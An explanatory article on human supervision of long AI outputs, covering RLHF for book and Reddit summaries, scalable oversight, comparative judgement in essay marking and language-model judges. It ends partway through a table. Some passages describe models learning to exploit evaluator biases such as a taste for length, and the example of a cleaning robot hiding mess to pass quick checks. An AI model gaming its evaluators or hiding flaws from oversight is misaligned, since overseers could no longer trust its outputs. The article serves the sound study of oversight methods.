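# How people supervise AI outputs that take too long to check: summaries, reports and other long work

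## Why long outputs are hard to judge

Developers of language models rely on people to judge which outputs are better. An evaluator (also called a labeler, annotator or judge) reads two answers to the same request and picks one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer that evaluators pick. For a short answer on a familiar topic, this takes a minute or two. But suppose the answers are page-long summaries of a novel the evaluator hasn't read. Both read smoothly, but in one the heroine leaves her husband near the end, and in the other she stays. The evaluator can read the novel to find out which is right, or choose based on style or a hunch.

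Any output based on a large body of material is hard to judge for the same reason, whether it is a summary of a long hospital stay or a report that draws on hundreds of documents. To judge it properly, someone has to consult the source text (the material the output is about), and the reading can take many times longer than the judgement itself.

### How judgements train a model

The usual way to train a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) applied it to summaries of short online posts. The researchers started with a language model that had learned to predict the next word in a large body of text, and trained it further to imitate summaries written by people, called demonstrations. Evaluators then compared pairs of summaries of the same post and chose the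 better one. The researchers used these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score any summary, with higher scores for the kind that evaluators tended to prefer. Finally, the first model wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the first model to produce high-scoring summaries more often.

The reward model scores summaries during training because people are too slow to score them all. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to entire novels. Its reinforcement learning ran for up to 200,000 episodes, and each needed a score for a newly written summary, which was more than evaluators could have supplied by hand.

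The evaluators' choices are the only information about quality in this loop. Random errors make the reward model learn more slowly and need more data, but if the evaluators err in the same direction, it learns the error as though it were quality, and the first model then learns to produce more of whatever misled them. A preference for length is the standard example. Wu and colleagues told evaluators to judge each summary relative to its length, partly because a model whose evaluators favour longer summaries will write the longest ones it can. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which the evaluators' idea of a good summary differed from the researchers', and the trained model wrote summaries that the evaluators rated highly but the researchers thought fairly poor.

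Testing the finished model does not reliably expose such errors. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers usually test a reward model by training a system on it and asking people to judge the results. Human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so their failures are correlated. An evaluator who cannot spot an invented plot twist during training will probably not spot it in the test either.

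### Scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, named this problem "scalable oversight": how to train a system well when people can give only a limited amount of careful judgement. Their example is a robot that cleans an office. The designers want it to do work that a user would rate highly after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody can inspect for hours after every training run. Instead they use quicker signals, such as whether the user looks happy or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot that hides the mess under the rug passes both tests. The paper's main suggestion is to combine rare, careful judgements with frequent, quick ones, and to learn when the quick ones are reliable.

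The term "scalable oversight" has since widened. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites both the 2016 definition and a 2022 definition from Bowman and colleagues, which concerns supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The evaluator may therefore lack time, skill, or both. Someone judging a summary of a novel mostly lacks time, since nearly any adult reader could judge it after finishing the book. This makes novels convenient for research, because researchers can test a shortcut by paying someone to read the whole book and checking whether the two verdicts agree. Evidence from everyday use is harder to find. According to *Comprehension Audits*, there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

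### What each criterion makes the evaluator read

How much of the source text an evaluator needs depends on the criterion they are judging. Wu and colleagues gave their evaluators three main criteria: coherence, accuracy and coverage.

Coherence is whether the summary is clear and consistent. The guidelines required evaluators to ignore the passage when they judged it, so judging it takes only as long as reading the summary. In *SEAHORSE* (2023), a multilingual dataset of human ratings of summaries, annotators can see only the summary when they answer the first three questions, one of which is whether the summary repeats itself. They judge afterwards whether the article supports the summary and whether the summary captures the article's main ideas.

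A summary is accurate, or "faithful" in many papers, if the source text supports what it states. To judge this, an evaluator needs the relevant passages. When a statement corresponds to a page or two of the book, someone who knows where to look can confirm it quickly. But the relevant passage can be longer than it seems. Wu and colleagues describe a scene in *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks the main character for her hand. Their model saw only that stretch of text and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage, but the rest of the chapter makes plain that he wanted a dance. An evaluator with the same few pages could easily have missed the mistake. Other statements depend on the whole book. For example, "he never learns the truth" is correct only if no chapter contradicts it.

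Coverage is whether the summary includes what matters. The guidelines asked that a summary include only important things and leave out nothing more important. An evaluator needs the whole source text to judge this, because an omission leaves "no output span to inspect" (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*). A suspicious reader may stop at a false statement in the summary, but has no text to stop at when a death or a motive is missing.

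*OmitEHR* (2026) describes a system that looks for omissions in language models' summaries of hospital notes. The system must judge whether each sentence in a patient's notes belongs in a summary and whether the summary contains it. It learns which sentences belong from summaries that clinicians wrote in the past. It then selects a fixed number of the most important sentences and shows a reviewer the ones missing from the summary. Selecting more sentences catches more omissions but makes the review longer. With a novel, there is less to learn from, and importance is harder to judge, since a remark in the third chapter may matter only because of something in the thirtieth.

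Software does not yet remove the need to read. Karkehabadi and colleagues tested an indirect method on 80 pairs of summaries. In each pair, one summary contained a chosen fact and the other left it out. They changed the fact in the source text (for example, from "three quarters" of schools to "two thirds") and measured how far this lowered the probability that a language model assigned to the unchanged summary. A large drop suggests that the summary contains the fact. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the method scored between 0.71 and 0.78 with one replacement per fact, and between 0.76 and 0.83 when they averaged over several replacements. Much of this performance came from sensitivity to wording. After they subtracted the effect of rewording that kept the meaning the same, the single-replacement scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.62. Someone also has to name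 the fact beforehand, which is most of the work of checking a summary of a long book.

Even evaluators who have the source text may judge largely from the summary. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, had crowd workers rate 12 systems' summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 5. In one version, the workers never saw the article and rated how much they liked the summary. In another, they had the article and judged whether the summary covered its important information. Averaged by system, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.926, and both rose steeply with the length of the summary. Workers agreed with one another somewhat less when they had the article. In a small follow-up with four annotators, each person's rating without the article predicted their rating with it better than the other annotators' ratings did.

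This does not prove that the workers ignored the articles, since a system that writes pleasing summaries may also be good at choosing what to include. Individual summaries also varied considerably around the averages, and the systems are old. But when workers compared the same summaries with a human-written reference, the resulting scores had a weak negative correlation (−0.247) with the article-based ratings. That figure also calls for some caution, because the references were short and not always good. Still, these were news articles that a person can read in minutes, and evaluators would probably not give more weight to a source text that takes days to read.

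### The arithmetic of reading

Wu and colleagues recorded how long their evaluators took. For a short passage from a novel they estimate 2.5 minutes to read it, 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it, and 4 minutes to write a summary as a demonstration. Let R be the reading time, J the time for one judgement, and k the number of comparisons that an evaluator makes after a single reading. Then

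$$\text{cost per comparison} = \frac{R}{k} + J$$

With one comparison per reading, each comparison takes 4.0 minutes, of which 2.5 are spent reading the passage and 1.5 comparing the summaries. The team therefore had evaluators compare all three pairs from three summaries of the same passage, which spreads the reading over three comparisons and lowers the expected time to 2.3 minutes each. The measured time was 1.8 minutes, perhaps because each summary appears in two pairs and evaluators don't need to digest it twice. Three summaries can be ranked in only six orders, so the three comparisons provide about 2.6 bits of information, slightly less than the 3 bits that three unrelated comparisons could provide. A demonstration took 6.5 minutes, including reading, so comparisons were roughly three times as fast to collect.

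For a whole book, the judging time hardly matters next to the reading time. The evaluators who read full novels took over 12 hours on average, plus more than an hour to write a summary. The last three rows of the table illustrate this by putting 12 hours into the same formula. They are not measurements, and they are optimistic because they assume that comparing two book summaries still takes only 1.5 minutes.

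| Source text | Reading time (R) | Comparisons per reading (k) | Cost per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short passage | 2.5 minutes | 1 | 4.0 minutes |
| Short passage | 2.5 minutes | 3 | 2.3 minutes (1.8 measured) |
| Whole book | 12 hours | 1 | about 12 hours |
| Whole book | 12 hours | 3 | about 4 hours |
| Whole book | 12 hours | about 860 | 2.3 minutes |

An evaluator who read one book would have to compare 42 summaries of it in every possible pairing to make 860 comparisons. At 1.5 minutes each, that would take more than 21 hours on top of the reading. The information gained would not grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, because an ordering of 42 summaries holds at most about 170 bits. All of it would also concern a single book, whereas a reward model has to learn what makes a summary good across many books. Wu and colleagues make the same point about their own budget,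 noting that the working hours that could produce 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons on parts of books would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 whole books.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Most proposals for reducing the work of checking assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) state this assumption explicitly in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. If it holds, people can train a model to do things that they could not do themselves. The paper uses an example from computer science, in which finding a round trip that visits every point in a large network exactly once can take impractically long, but anyone can verify a proposed trip by following it. Formal research has largely kept to problems of this general kind. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026)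 notes that work on scalable oversight generally assumes that some procedure can certify that the AI system's answer to a task is correct.

Evidence from professional work gives the assumption some support. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations and had experts compare the finished products without knowing who or what had made them. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average, while a comparison took a little over an hour. But the experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so a comparison did not settle which product was better.

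Judging went faster in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which gave AI agents freelance projects such as animations and floor plans. Evaluators needed 11.4 minutes on average to decide whether a client would accept the work, and 17.4 minutes to compare two agents' attempts. They agreed on acceptance 94.4% of the time. But the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects acceptably, and many failures were easy to spot. About a third of the deliverables were incomplete, and more than a sixth had corrupted files. Bad work is quick to reject, so figures from weak systems make checking look easier than it will be for strong ones. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

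Book summaries fit the assumption poorly. By the timings above, a person takes about 13 hours to summarize a novel they haven't read, including 12 hours of reading. Checking a summary with full care requires the same 12 hours of reading, so the evaluator saves only about an hour of writing. The model writes its summary without using any of the evaluator's time.

Leike and colleagues note an exception to their claim that judging an answer is easier than finding it: for yes-or-no questions, the two are equally hard. They argue that judging becomes easier again if the user also asks for an explanation. They also list tasks that people cannot evaluate unaided, including machine code, where the evaluator lacks the expertise, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects come too late. In long texts, the evidence can also be scattered. Wu and colleagues give the example of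 love or resentment that builds up through details too small for any chapter summary to mention. A checker who samples a few chapters will miss the theme, as a summariser would.

It is easier to show that a summary omits something important than to confirm that it doesn't. Someone must know the whole book to confirm that the summary covers it, but one important missing event is enough to show that it doesn't, and an evaluator who has the page number can check that event in minutes. Much therefore depends on whether another person or model can reliably find the page.

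Several methods reduce the work of judging long outputs. Choosing between two outputs can be quicker than scoring each one, and a reward model trained on those choices then does most of the judging. Splitting a book into passages reduces the reading needed for each judgement, and evaluators can also check a summary claim by claim. Leike and colleagues proposed using models with narrower tasks, such as extracting a novel's plot, to help a person judge the novel. Later work has tried models that write critiques of specific flaws, and pairs of models that debate before a judge who has not read the passage under discussion. For research reports, developers write rubrics, which are lists of criteria graded one by one, and often have another language model do the grading. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) links the rise of such model judges to the cost of human preference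 data. Humans still do most of the reviewing of research papers and code, except where the author can supply a formal proof that a computer checks line by line.

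## School essays: marking by comparison

An exam essay is easier to judge than a book summary in one respect, because the examiner has no source text to read. Marking is still slow, and examiners often disagree. In England they usually use an analytical mark scheme, which describes several levels of performance for each skill and gives a range of marks for each level. Because marking this way takes so long, exam boards typically have only one examiner mark each essay, so a student's result depends partly on how strict that examiner is.

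In comparative judgement, examiners see two essays at a time and pick the better one instead of marking each. Differences in strictness don't affect the result, because an examiner who would take five marks off every essay will still pick the same one from a pair. Steedle and Ferrara (2016), in *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring*, list removing certain scorer biases as one of the method's advantages, and add that judges may need less training.

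### From choices to a scale

The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published his "law of comparative judgment" in 1927. He argued that people are better at comparing things than at judging them one at a time. In his account, a person's impression of an item's quality varies a little from one occasion to the next. The weaker of two essays will therefore sometimes look better if they are close in quality, but almost never if they are far apart. This means the share of judges who prefer one essay indicates how far apart the two are.

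Most studies now use the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, to turn choices into scores. Each essay has a score, and the probability that essay A (with score a) beats essay B (with score b) depends only on the difference between them:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-b)}}$$

When two essays have equal scores, each wins half the time. If essay A's score is 1 higher than essay B's, A wins 73% of the time. A gap of 2 raises that to 88%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. The scores aren't known in advance, so software finds the set of scores that makes all the judges' choices most probable.

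The fitted scores also predict how essays that no judge has compared would fare against each other. If A is one point above B, and B is one point above C, then A should beat C 88% of the time. Unlike a simple count of wins, the model also accounts for the strength of the opposing essays, so six wins out of ten against strong essays earn a higher score than six out of ten against weak ones. This adjustment matters most when judges see only some of the pairs. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites a test by Liusie, Raina and colleagues that used language models as judges. In that test, counting wins and Bradley-Terry performed almost identically on a full set of comparisons, while Bradley-Terry did slightly but consistently better on a partial set.

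Judges usually compare only some of the possible pairs, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of essays. A hundred essays make 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. If each essay appears in ten comparisons, the judges make 500 comparisons in total, since each one covers two essays.

In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, for example, Walland and Benton (2026) took 150 handwritten essays from an English Language GCSE, an exam that students in England usually take at 16. Software paired the essays at random, and 15 experienced examiners judged 100 pairs each, with no ties allowed, so that every essay appeared in 20 comparisons. The researchers asked for a holistic judgement guided by the skills under assessment, told examiners not to re-mark the essays, and assured them that "gut reaction/instinct is fine". They then fitted a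 scale to all the choices. They discarded one examiner's choices because these fitted the scale so poorly, which left an average of 18.67 comparisons per essay.

### How many comparisons a reliable scale needs

The usual measure of quality for such a scale is its reliability, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between essays and not from error:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{SD^2 - MSE}{SD^2}$$

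Here SD² is the variance of the fitted scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. A value of 1 would mean no error.

*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) pooled 49 assessments. Each piece of work had to appear in 10 to 14 comparisons to reach a reliability of .70, and in 26 to 37 to reach .90. Each choice compares two essays, so 100 essays need 500 to 700 choices for .70 and 1,300 to 1,850 for .90. The 500 choices in the example above are therefore enough for only modest reliability.

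Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, collected the judges' original choices from 101 judging sessions, about three quarters of them in education. They recommend a reliability of at least .80 and 20 comparisons per item, which means 1,000 choices for 100 essays, since each choice compares two essays. They base the .80 threshold on a more direct check, in which they split the judges into two random groups, fitted a separate scale to each group's choices and correlated the scores. In 32 of the 35 sessions where the reliability statistic for one group was above .80, the two groups' scores correlated above .70. At lower values, agreement between the groups was less dependable.

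### Time and agreement with marks

Walland and Benton found that their examiners took 3.65 minutes to compare two essays and 8.92 minutes to mark one essay with the ordinary mark scheme. But when each essay appears in ten comparisons, examiners make five comparisons for every essay, since each comparison covers two. That takes about 18 minutes per essay, twice as long as ordinary marking.

They also checked the scores against the marks the same students received for a similar essay in another exam. The table shows this as the correlation with a second essay. The two extra methods are "levels only", where examiners choose a level for each skill without choosing a mark within it, and "packs of ten", where they rank ten essays at once.

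| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with a second essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark scheme, one examiner | 1 | 149 | .61 to .73 (earlier studies) | .60 to .64 |
| Pairs | 4 | 122 | .38 | .61 |
| Pairs | 10 | 304 | .75 | .71 |
| Pairs | 18.67 | 568 | .87 | .74 |
| Packs of ten | 3 | 153 | .80 | .58 |
| Levels only | 3 | 157 | .84 | .71 |

Scores from the full set of comparisons predicted students' marks on the other essay better than the original marks did (.74 against .64 for the same essays), a statistically significant difference. The full set took almost four times as many hours as ordinary marking. When the hours were about the same, comparing pairs of essays gave scores with poor reliability.

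In levels-only marking, three examiners each spent about three minutes on an essay without comparing it with others. This worked roughly as well as making ten comparisons per essay, and took about half the time. Much of the advantage of comparative judgement may therefore come from having several people read each essay quickly, and less from comparing essays. The evidence is limited because each method was used on a different set of essays, and reliability could not be measured in the same way for every method. Still, anyone who credits comparison with an improvement should check how many more people read the work.

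An examiner can rank a pack of ten essays in about half an hour, which settles 45 pairs. This spreads the reading over many comparisons, as Wu and colleagues did when their evaluators compared three summaries of one passage. The scale built from these rankings was reliable but predicted the second essay less well, although ordinary marks also did slightly worse on that set of essays.

No More Marking, which runs comparative judgement for schools, gives far shorter times in its guide *How long does it take to assess one class’s essays*. The guide allows 20 to 30 seconds per choice. A class of 30 needs 300 choices, which take two and a half hours, half the time the guide gives for traditional marking. School writing is often shorter than a GCSE essay, but judges working at that speed are probably skimming. The procedure records which essay a judge chose, but not how much of either essay the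 judge read.

### Choosing the pairs

When essays are paired at random, judges spend some of their time on pairs where the better essay is obvious. Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparing two equally good essays gives about five and a half times as much information about the gap between them as comparing two essays three points apart on the model's scale. Adaptive comparative judgement uses the results so far to choose the next pairs. In *Five go marking an exam question*, Barber compares it to a Swiss-system chess tournament, where players meet opponents with similar results.

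The assessment researcher Pollitt was its main advocate. Barber reports that Pollitt and others claimed reliabilities typically above .93 after 9 to 12 rounds, compared with .6 to .7 for conventional mark schemes. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of .97 when 23 teachers and examiners judged 564 geography essays.

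Bramley, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, disputed these figures in *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment*. He reported that adaptive pairing inflates the statistic, which can exceed .8 even when the choices are random. If every judge tossed a coin, some essays would still win their first few comparisons and move up the scale. The software would then pair them mostly with other early winners, so few later choices could close the gap with the early losers, and each further win would count as a win over a strong opponent. The scores would spread out, and the reliability formula treats a wider spread as evidence of real differences between essays.

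Data from real sessions fit this account. Kinnear and colleagues found that sessions with fewer than 52 comparisons per item had an average reliability of .92 with adaptive pairing and .85 without it. They excluded the adaptive sessions when making their recommendations.

Supporters of the method have accepted part of the criticism. Kimbell (2022), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, agrees that Bramley's work identified a problem in the adaptive part of the algorithm, and compares it to the early faults of other inventions. RM Compare, which sells an adaptive tool, claims in *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* that later development has made its results both efficient and reliable. A better test than the disputed statistic would be to have two groups of judges work separately from the start, each with its own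 adaptive pairings, and correlate their scores, because judges who chose at random would produce scores with a correlation near zero.

### What the scale leaves out

Examiners who choose between two essays don't give reasons for their choice. Walland and Benton told examiners that they need not explain or justify their decisions, and note that this runs against a trend towards more transparency in assessment. A student learns how the essay ranked, but not what was wrong with it.

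The scale also has no fixed zero. Adding ten points to every score leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so the best of a hundred poor essays can have the same score as the best of a hundred good ones. Someone has to set the pass mark separately. This is a serious problem for AI outputs, because when two summaries both invent the ending of a novel, the comparison still ranks one above the other.

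Comparison also does not remove a bias that all the judges share. Strictness cancels out because it affects both essays in a pair equally, but a taste for neat handwriting favours the neater essay. If every judge has that taste, their choices will agree and the reliability will be high, but the scale will partly measure handwriting. Adding more judges with the same taste would make the scale more precise without reducing the bias. Walland and Benton list shared bias as a remaining concern about the method.

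### Language models as judges

No More Marking first asked language models to give each piece of writing a mark. It reports in *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* that the models made baffling errors and often disagreed with the human consensus, but did much better when asked to choose between two pieces. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* describes a trial with 5,251 first-year secondary pupils at 44 schools. The AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions. In No More Marking's previous assessment of that year group, human judges had agreed with one another 87% of the time.

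These percentages depend heavily on how far apart the paired essays are in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two equally good judges agree on 61% of pairs whose scores differ by 1 and on 91% of pairs whose scores differ by 3. The figures for the AI and for human judges also come from different rounds of assessment, so the six-point difference between them is only a rough guide to how the AI compares with a human judge.

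No More Marking has since expanded the service, and its *Solving marking at scale!* (2026) reports using a blend of human and AI judgements on nearly half a million pieces of writing. It recommends that AI make 90% of the judgements, which still lets a human see each piece twice. It says that it has yet to find a major disagreement in which the AI's judgement was wrong, but that the AI does make mistakes earlier, when it transcribes pupils' handwriting and sometimes improves the writing. These claims come from No More Marking itself, which sells the service.

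Research on law exams offers some support for marking by comparison. *SoK* (2026), a review of work on grading legal answers, describes a study in which attorneys judged answers at several levels of quality. When the attorneys compared answers, they recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, but when they scored answers with a rubric, they barely recovered it. A grader built on GPT-5.4 also matched the attorneys' orderings better when it compared answers than when it scored them with the rubric. On US exams, however, a model that used a rubric while comparing answers did only as well as ordinary rubric scoring.

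Some exam bodies and researchers still use scores rather than comparisons. NZQA (2026), New Zealand's qualifications authority, used an automated scoring model for a national writing assessment this year and had a process for sending some scripts to human markers. An outside review found no substantial differences in the model's agreement with human markers across gender, ethnicity or socioeconomic group. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that several language models agreed with human raters nearly as closely as the raters agreed with each other.

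AI marking has done less well on university work. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. Agreement with human marks, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was at best 0.616 at Cambridge and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan. All three models marked the weakest work too high and the strongest too low, even though GPT-5.4's prompt included an instruction to counter this tendency. Averaging the three models' marks did not help, because they shared the error.

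Comparison would avoid some of this, since marks that bunch in the middle can still put essays in the right order. But Corsi and colleagues also found that the models rewarded features of the language more strongly than human markers did, and a model with that preference would apply it whenever it chose between two essays. The review of legal grading also reports that models comparing answers are biased by the order in which the answers appear and by their length.

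## Reddit posts: training a model on human comparisons of summaries

Comparative judgement scores only the essays that judges have compared, but a reward model trained on people's choices can score text that nobody has read. Stiennon and colleagues built one for summaries of posts from Reddit, a discussion website. The posts were less than a page long, so evaluators could read the whole post before choosing between summaries, and a lack of reading time doesn't explain the problems that came up.

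Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary headed "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". The researchers began with about 3 million such posts. They removed duplicates, posts from forums that general readers would struggle to follow, and posts on certain sensitive topics. Because length affects how good a summary looks, they kept only posts whose summary was 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. This left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships.

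### Collecting the comparisons

The researchers wanted summaries that were "as good as possible, according to our judgments". They defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to someone who will read only the summary. They didn't have time to make all the comparisons themselves, so they hired evaluators through a freelancing platform and two labelling services. In paid training, new evaluators compared summaries that the researchers had already judged. Sometimes they were told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the evaluators who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They paid evaluators by the hour and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

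Before seeing a post, evaluators read the summaries and wrote down what each one seemed to mean. The researchers called these notes "naive interpretations". The order matters because someone who has just read the post knows what the summary is meant to convey, and can fill in missing information without noticing. For example, one young man had never gone on a proper date in his three years with a girlfriend, and was now taking someone he had met at a festival to the beach. His own summary began "First date after 3 years in a relationship". Someone who read only the summary could easily think a couple were finally going on a date after three years together, while someone who knew the story would probably see nothing wrong. The step takes little time, since it involves reading only a few dozen words, but it can't reveal what a summary leaves out.

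Evaluators then read the post and marked their choice on a nine-point scale, from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other. Most comparisons went to a single evaluator, but between 10% and 20% of each person's work came from a shared pool so the researchers could measure agreement. Most batches also included comparisons between the posters' own summaries and an early model's, which the researchers used to check whether the evaluators' standards were drifting.

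The published dataset has 64,832 comparisons, which took thousands of hours. The same number of comparisons for whole books would take about 260,000 hours, at the four hours each estimated earlier.

### From choices to a reward

To build the reward model, the researchers took a language model that they had trained to imitate the posters' summaries and added a final layer that outputs a single number. They then trained it to reduce this loss:

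$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -E_{(x,\,y_0,\,y_1,\,i)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i) - r_\theta(x,y_{1-i})\big)\right]$$

Here x is a post, y₀ and y₁ are two summaries of it, and i is 0 or 1 depending on which one the evaluator chose. D is the set of comparisons, and E means the average over it. The reward model gives summary y of post x the score r_θ(x, y), where θ stands for the numbers in the model that training adjusts. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the gap between two scores into a probability, as the Bradley-Terry model does for essays.

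If the chosen summary scores one point higher than the other, the reward model assigns the evaluator's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts θ to lower the average loss. The software used for essays fits a separate score to each essay, but a reward model computes the score from the text, so it can score a summary that nobody has compared with another.

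The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a second copy of the imitating model to write summaries that earn a high reward:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{RL}_\phi(y|x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y|x)}$$

π^SFT(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would write summary y for post x. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, the training by imitation.) π^RL_φ(y|x) is the same probability for the model in training, whose adjustable numbers are φ. The second term lowers the reward for a summary that the new model writes much more readily than the starting model would have, and β sets how heavily this counts. Averaged over the new model's summaries, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from where it began.

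In the main runs β was 0.05, and the larger of the two trained models ended at a KL divergence of 14. A typical summary from this model was about 1.2 million times as likely as under the starting model, which is a factor of about 1.4 per token for a 40-token summary. The penalty was 0.7 points. When two summaries' scores differ by that much, the reward model predicts that evaluators will choose the higher-scoring one two times in three.

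The penalty discourages the model from producing only one kind of summary. It also keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most trustworthy.

### What the training achieved

Evaluators compared the models' summaries with the ones the posters had written. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time when it came from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons of summaries, and 43% of the time when it came from a model ten times that size trained only to imitate posters. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons did better than both.

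Some of this improvement came from length, since the trained models wrote longer summaries within the limit. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from which models had written the summaries and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. They then set the lengths equal to estimate the preference without the advantage of length. The larger model's figure fell by about five percentage points, to about 65%. Length explained about a third of the gap between the larger model and an imitating model of the same size.

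Evaluators rated summaries from 1 to 7 and gave the top overall score to 45% of the larger feedback-trained model's summaries and 23% of the posters' own. Coverage improved most. The feedback-trained models also summarized news articles well, although the researchers had trained them to summarize only Reddit posts.

The models trained by imitation learned from whatever summaries Reddit posters had happened to write. Because of the cost, Stiennon and colleagues did not pay people to spend thousands of hours writing good summaries, so they could not test how well a model would do by imitating those. Their results therefore don't show that comparisons are a better use of evaluators' time than demonstrations.

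Before this, researchers commonly scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference and doesn't require anyone to read the summary. But ROUGE gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words, and it can give a high score to one that swaps two people's roles. The reference may also be poor. In a popular collection of news articles, evaluators preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary. The researchers looked at 20 cases where this preference was strong. In 13 of them the reference omitted a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article.

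The table gives the share of comparisons in which each measure agreed with an individual evaluator. In each column, both summaries came from the same model, and guessing would score 50%.

| Agreement with an evaluator | Imitating model, 1.3B | Imitating model, 6.7B | Feedback-trained model, 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another evaluator | 69% | 71% | 60% |
| Reward model (6.7B) | 71% | 70% | 62% |
| ROUGE | 58% | 57% | 50% |
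| Choosing the longer summary | 54% | 57% | 56% |

ROUGE agreed with evaluators about 57% of the time on the imitating models' summaries, but no more often than chance on the improved model's. Part of that drop comes from the comparisons being harder, since evaluators also seem to have agreed with each other less on the improved summaries (60% of the time, though with a standard error of 6 points). The reward model still did better than chance on those summaries. ROUGE was also a poor target to optimize for. When the researchers generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, human preference peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they selected with a reward model.

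### What agreement between evaluators shows

No answer key exists for these comparisons, so the researchers judged the evaluators' work by how often people agreed. On one set of summaries, evaluators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so the difference could be due to chance. On the hardest comparisons, agreement between researchers fell to about 65%. It reached about 95% when they discussed the summaries first, though people can agree after a discussion and still be wrong.

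Taking the majority choice of three evaluators, instead of one evaluator's choice, raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers still usually paid for only one opinion per comparison so that they could afford more comparisons.

A simple calculation helps to interpret these figures. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, and that each judge finds it independently with probability p. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

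$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Agreement of 73% then means that each judge is right about 84% of the time. A majority of three such judges would be right 93% of the time and would agree with a fourth judge 79% of the time, close to the 77% that the researchers found. So the figures are roughly what you would expect from careful people making independent mistakes.

But the agreement rates would be much the same if every judge leaned towards the longer summary, just as a shared taste for neat handwriting makes essay scores look reliable. The 77% also depends partly on how the researchers chose and trained their evaluators. It is good evidence that the evaluators had learned the researchers' standard, but it doesn't show whether that standard was a good one.

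Which summary is better sometimes depends on whether coverage or accuracy matters more. In one post, a bride-to-be whose mother had left when she was 14 feared that she would cry while trying on wedding dresses and offend her future mother-in-law. One summary reported that she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she had never expressed, and about whether her bridal party could get things done. The other mentioned only her fear of crying and giving offence, which was accurate but left out most of the post. Four evaluators chose the first and three the second. They could have disagreed this way even if they all understood both summaries perfectly.

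In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) used the same dataset to study how agreement among raters affects a reward model. They argue that high agreement often just means one summary is obviously worse. In one pair, all 22 votes went against a summary with a garbled sentence. In another, two reasonable summaries of a question about a road trip got 11 votes each.

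The researchers built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels and one drawn at random. The reward model trained on the spread predicted held-out choices best, and the one trained on the lowest agreement predicted them worst. The researchers also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

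| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | .35 | .75 | .51 |
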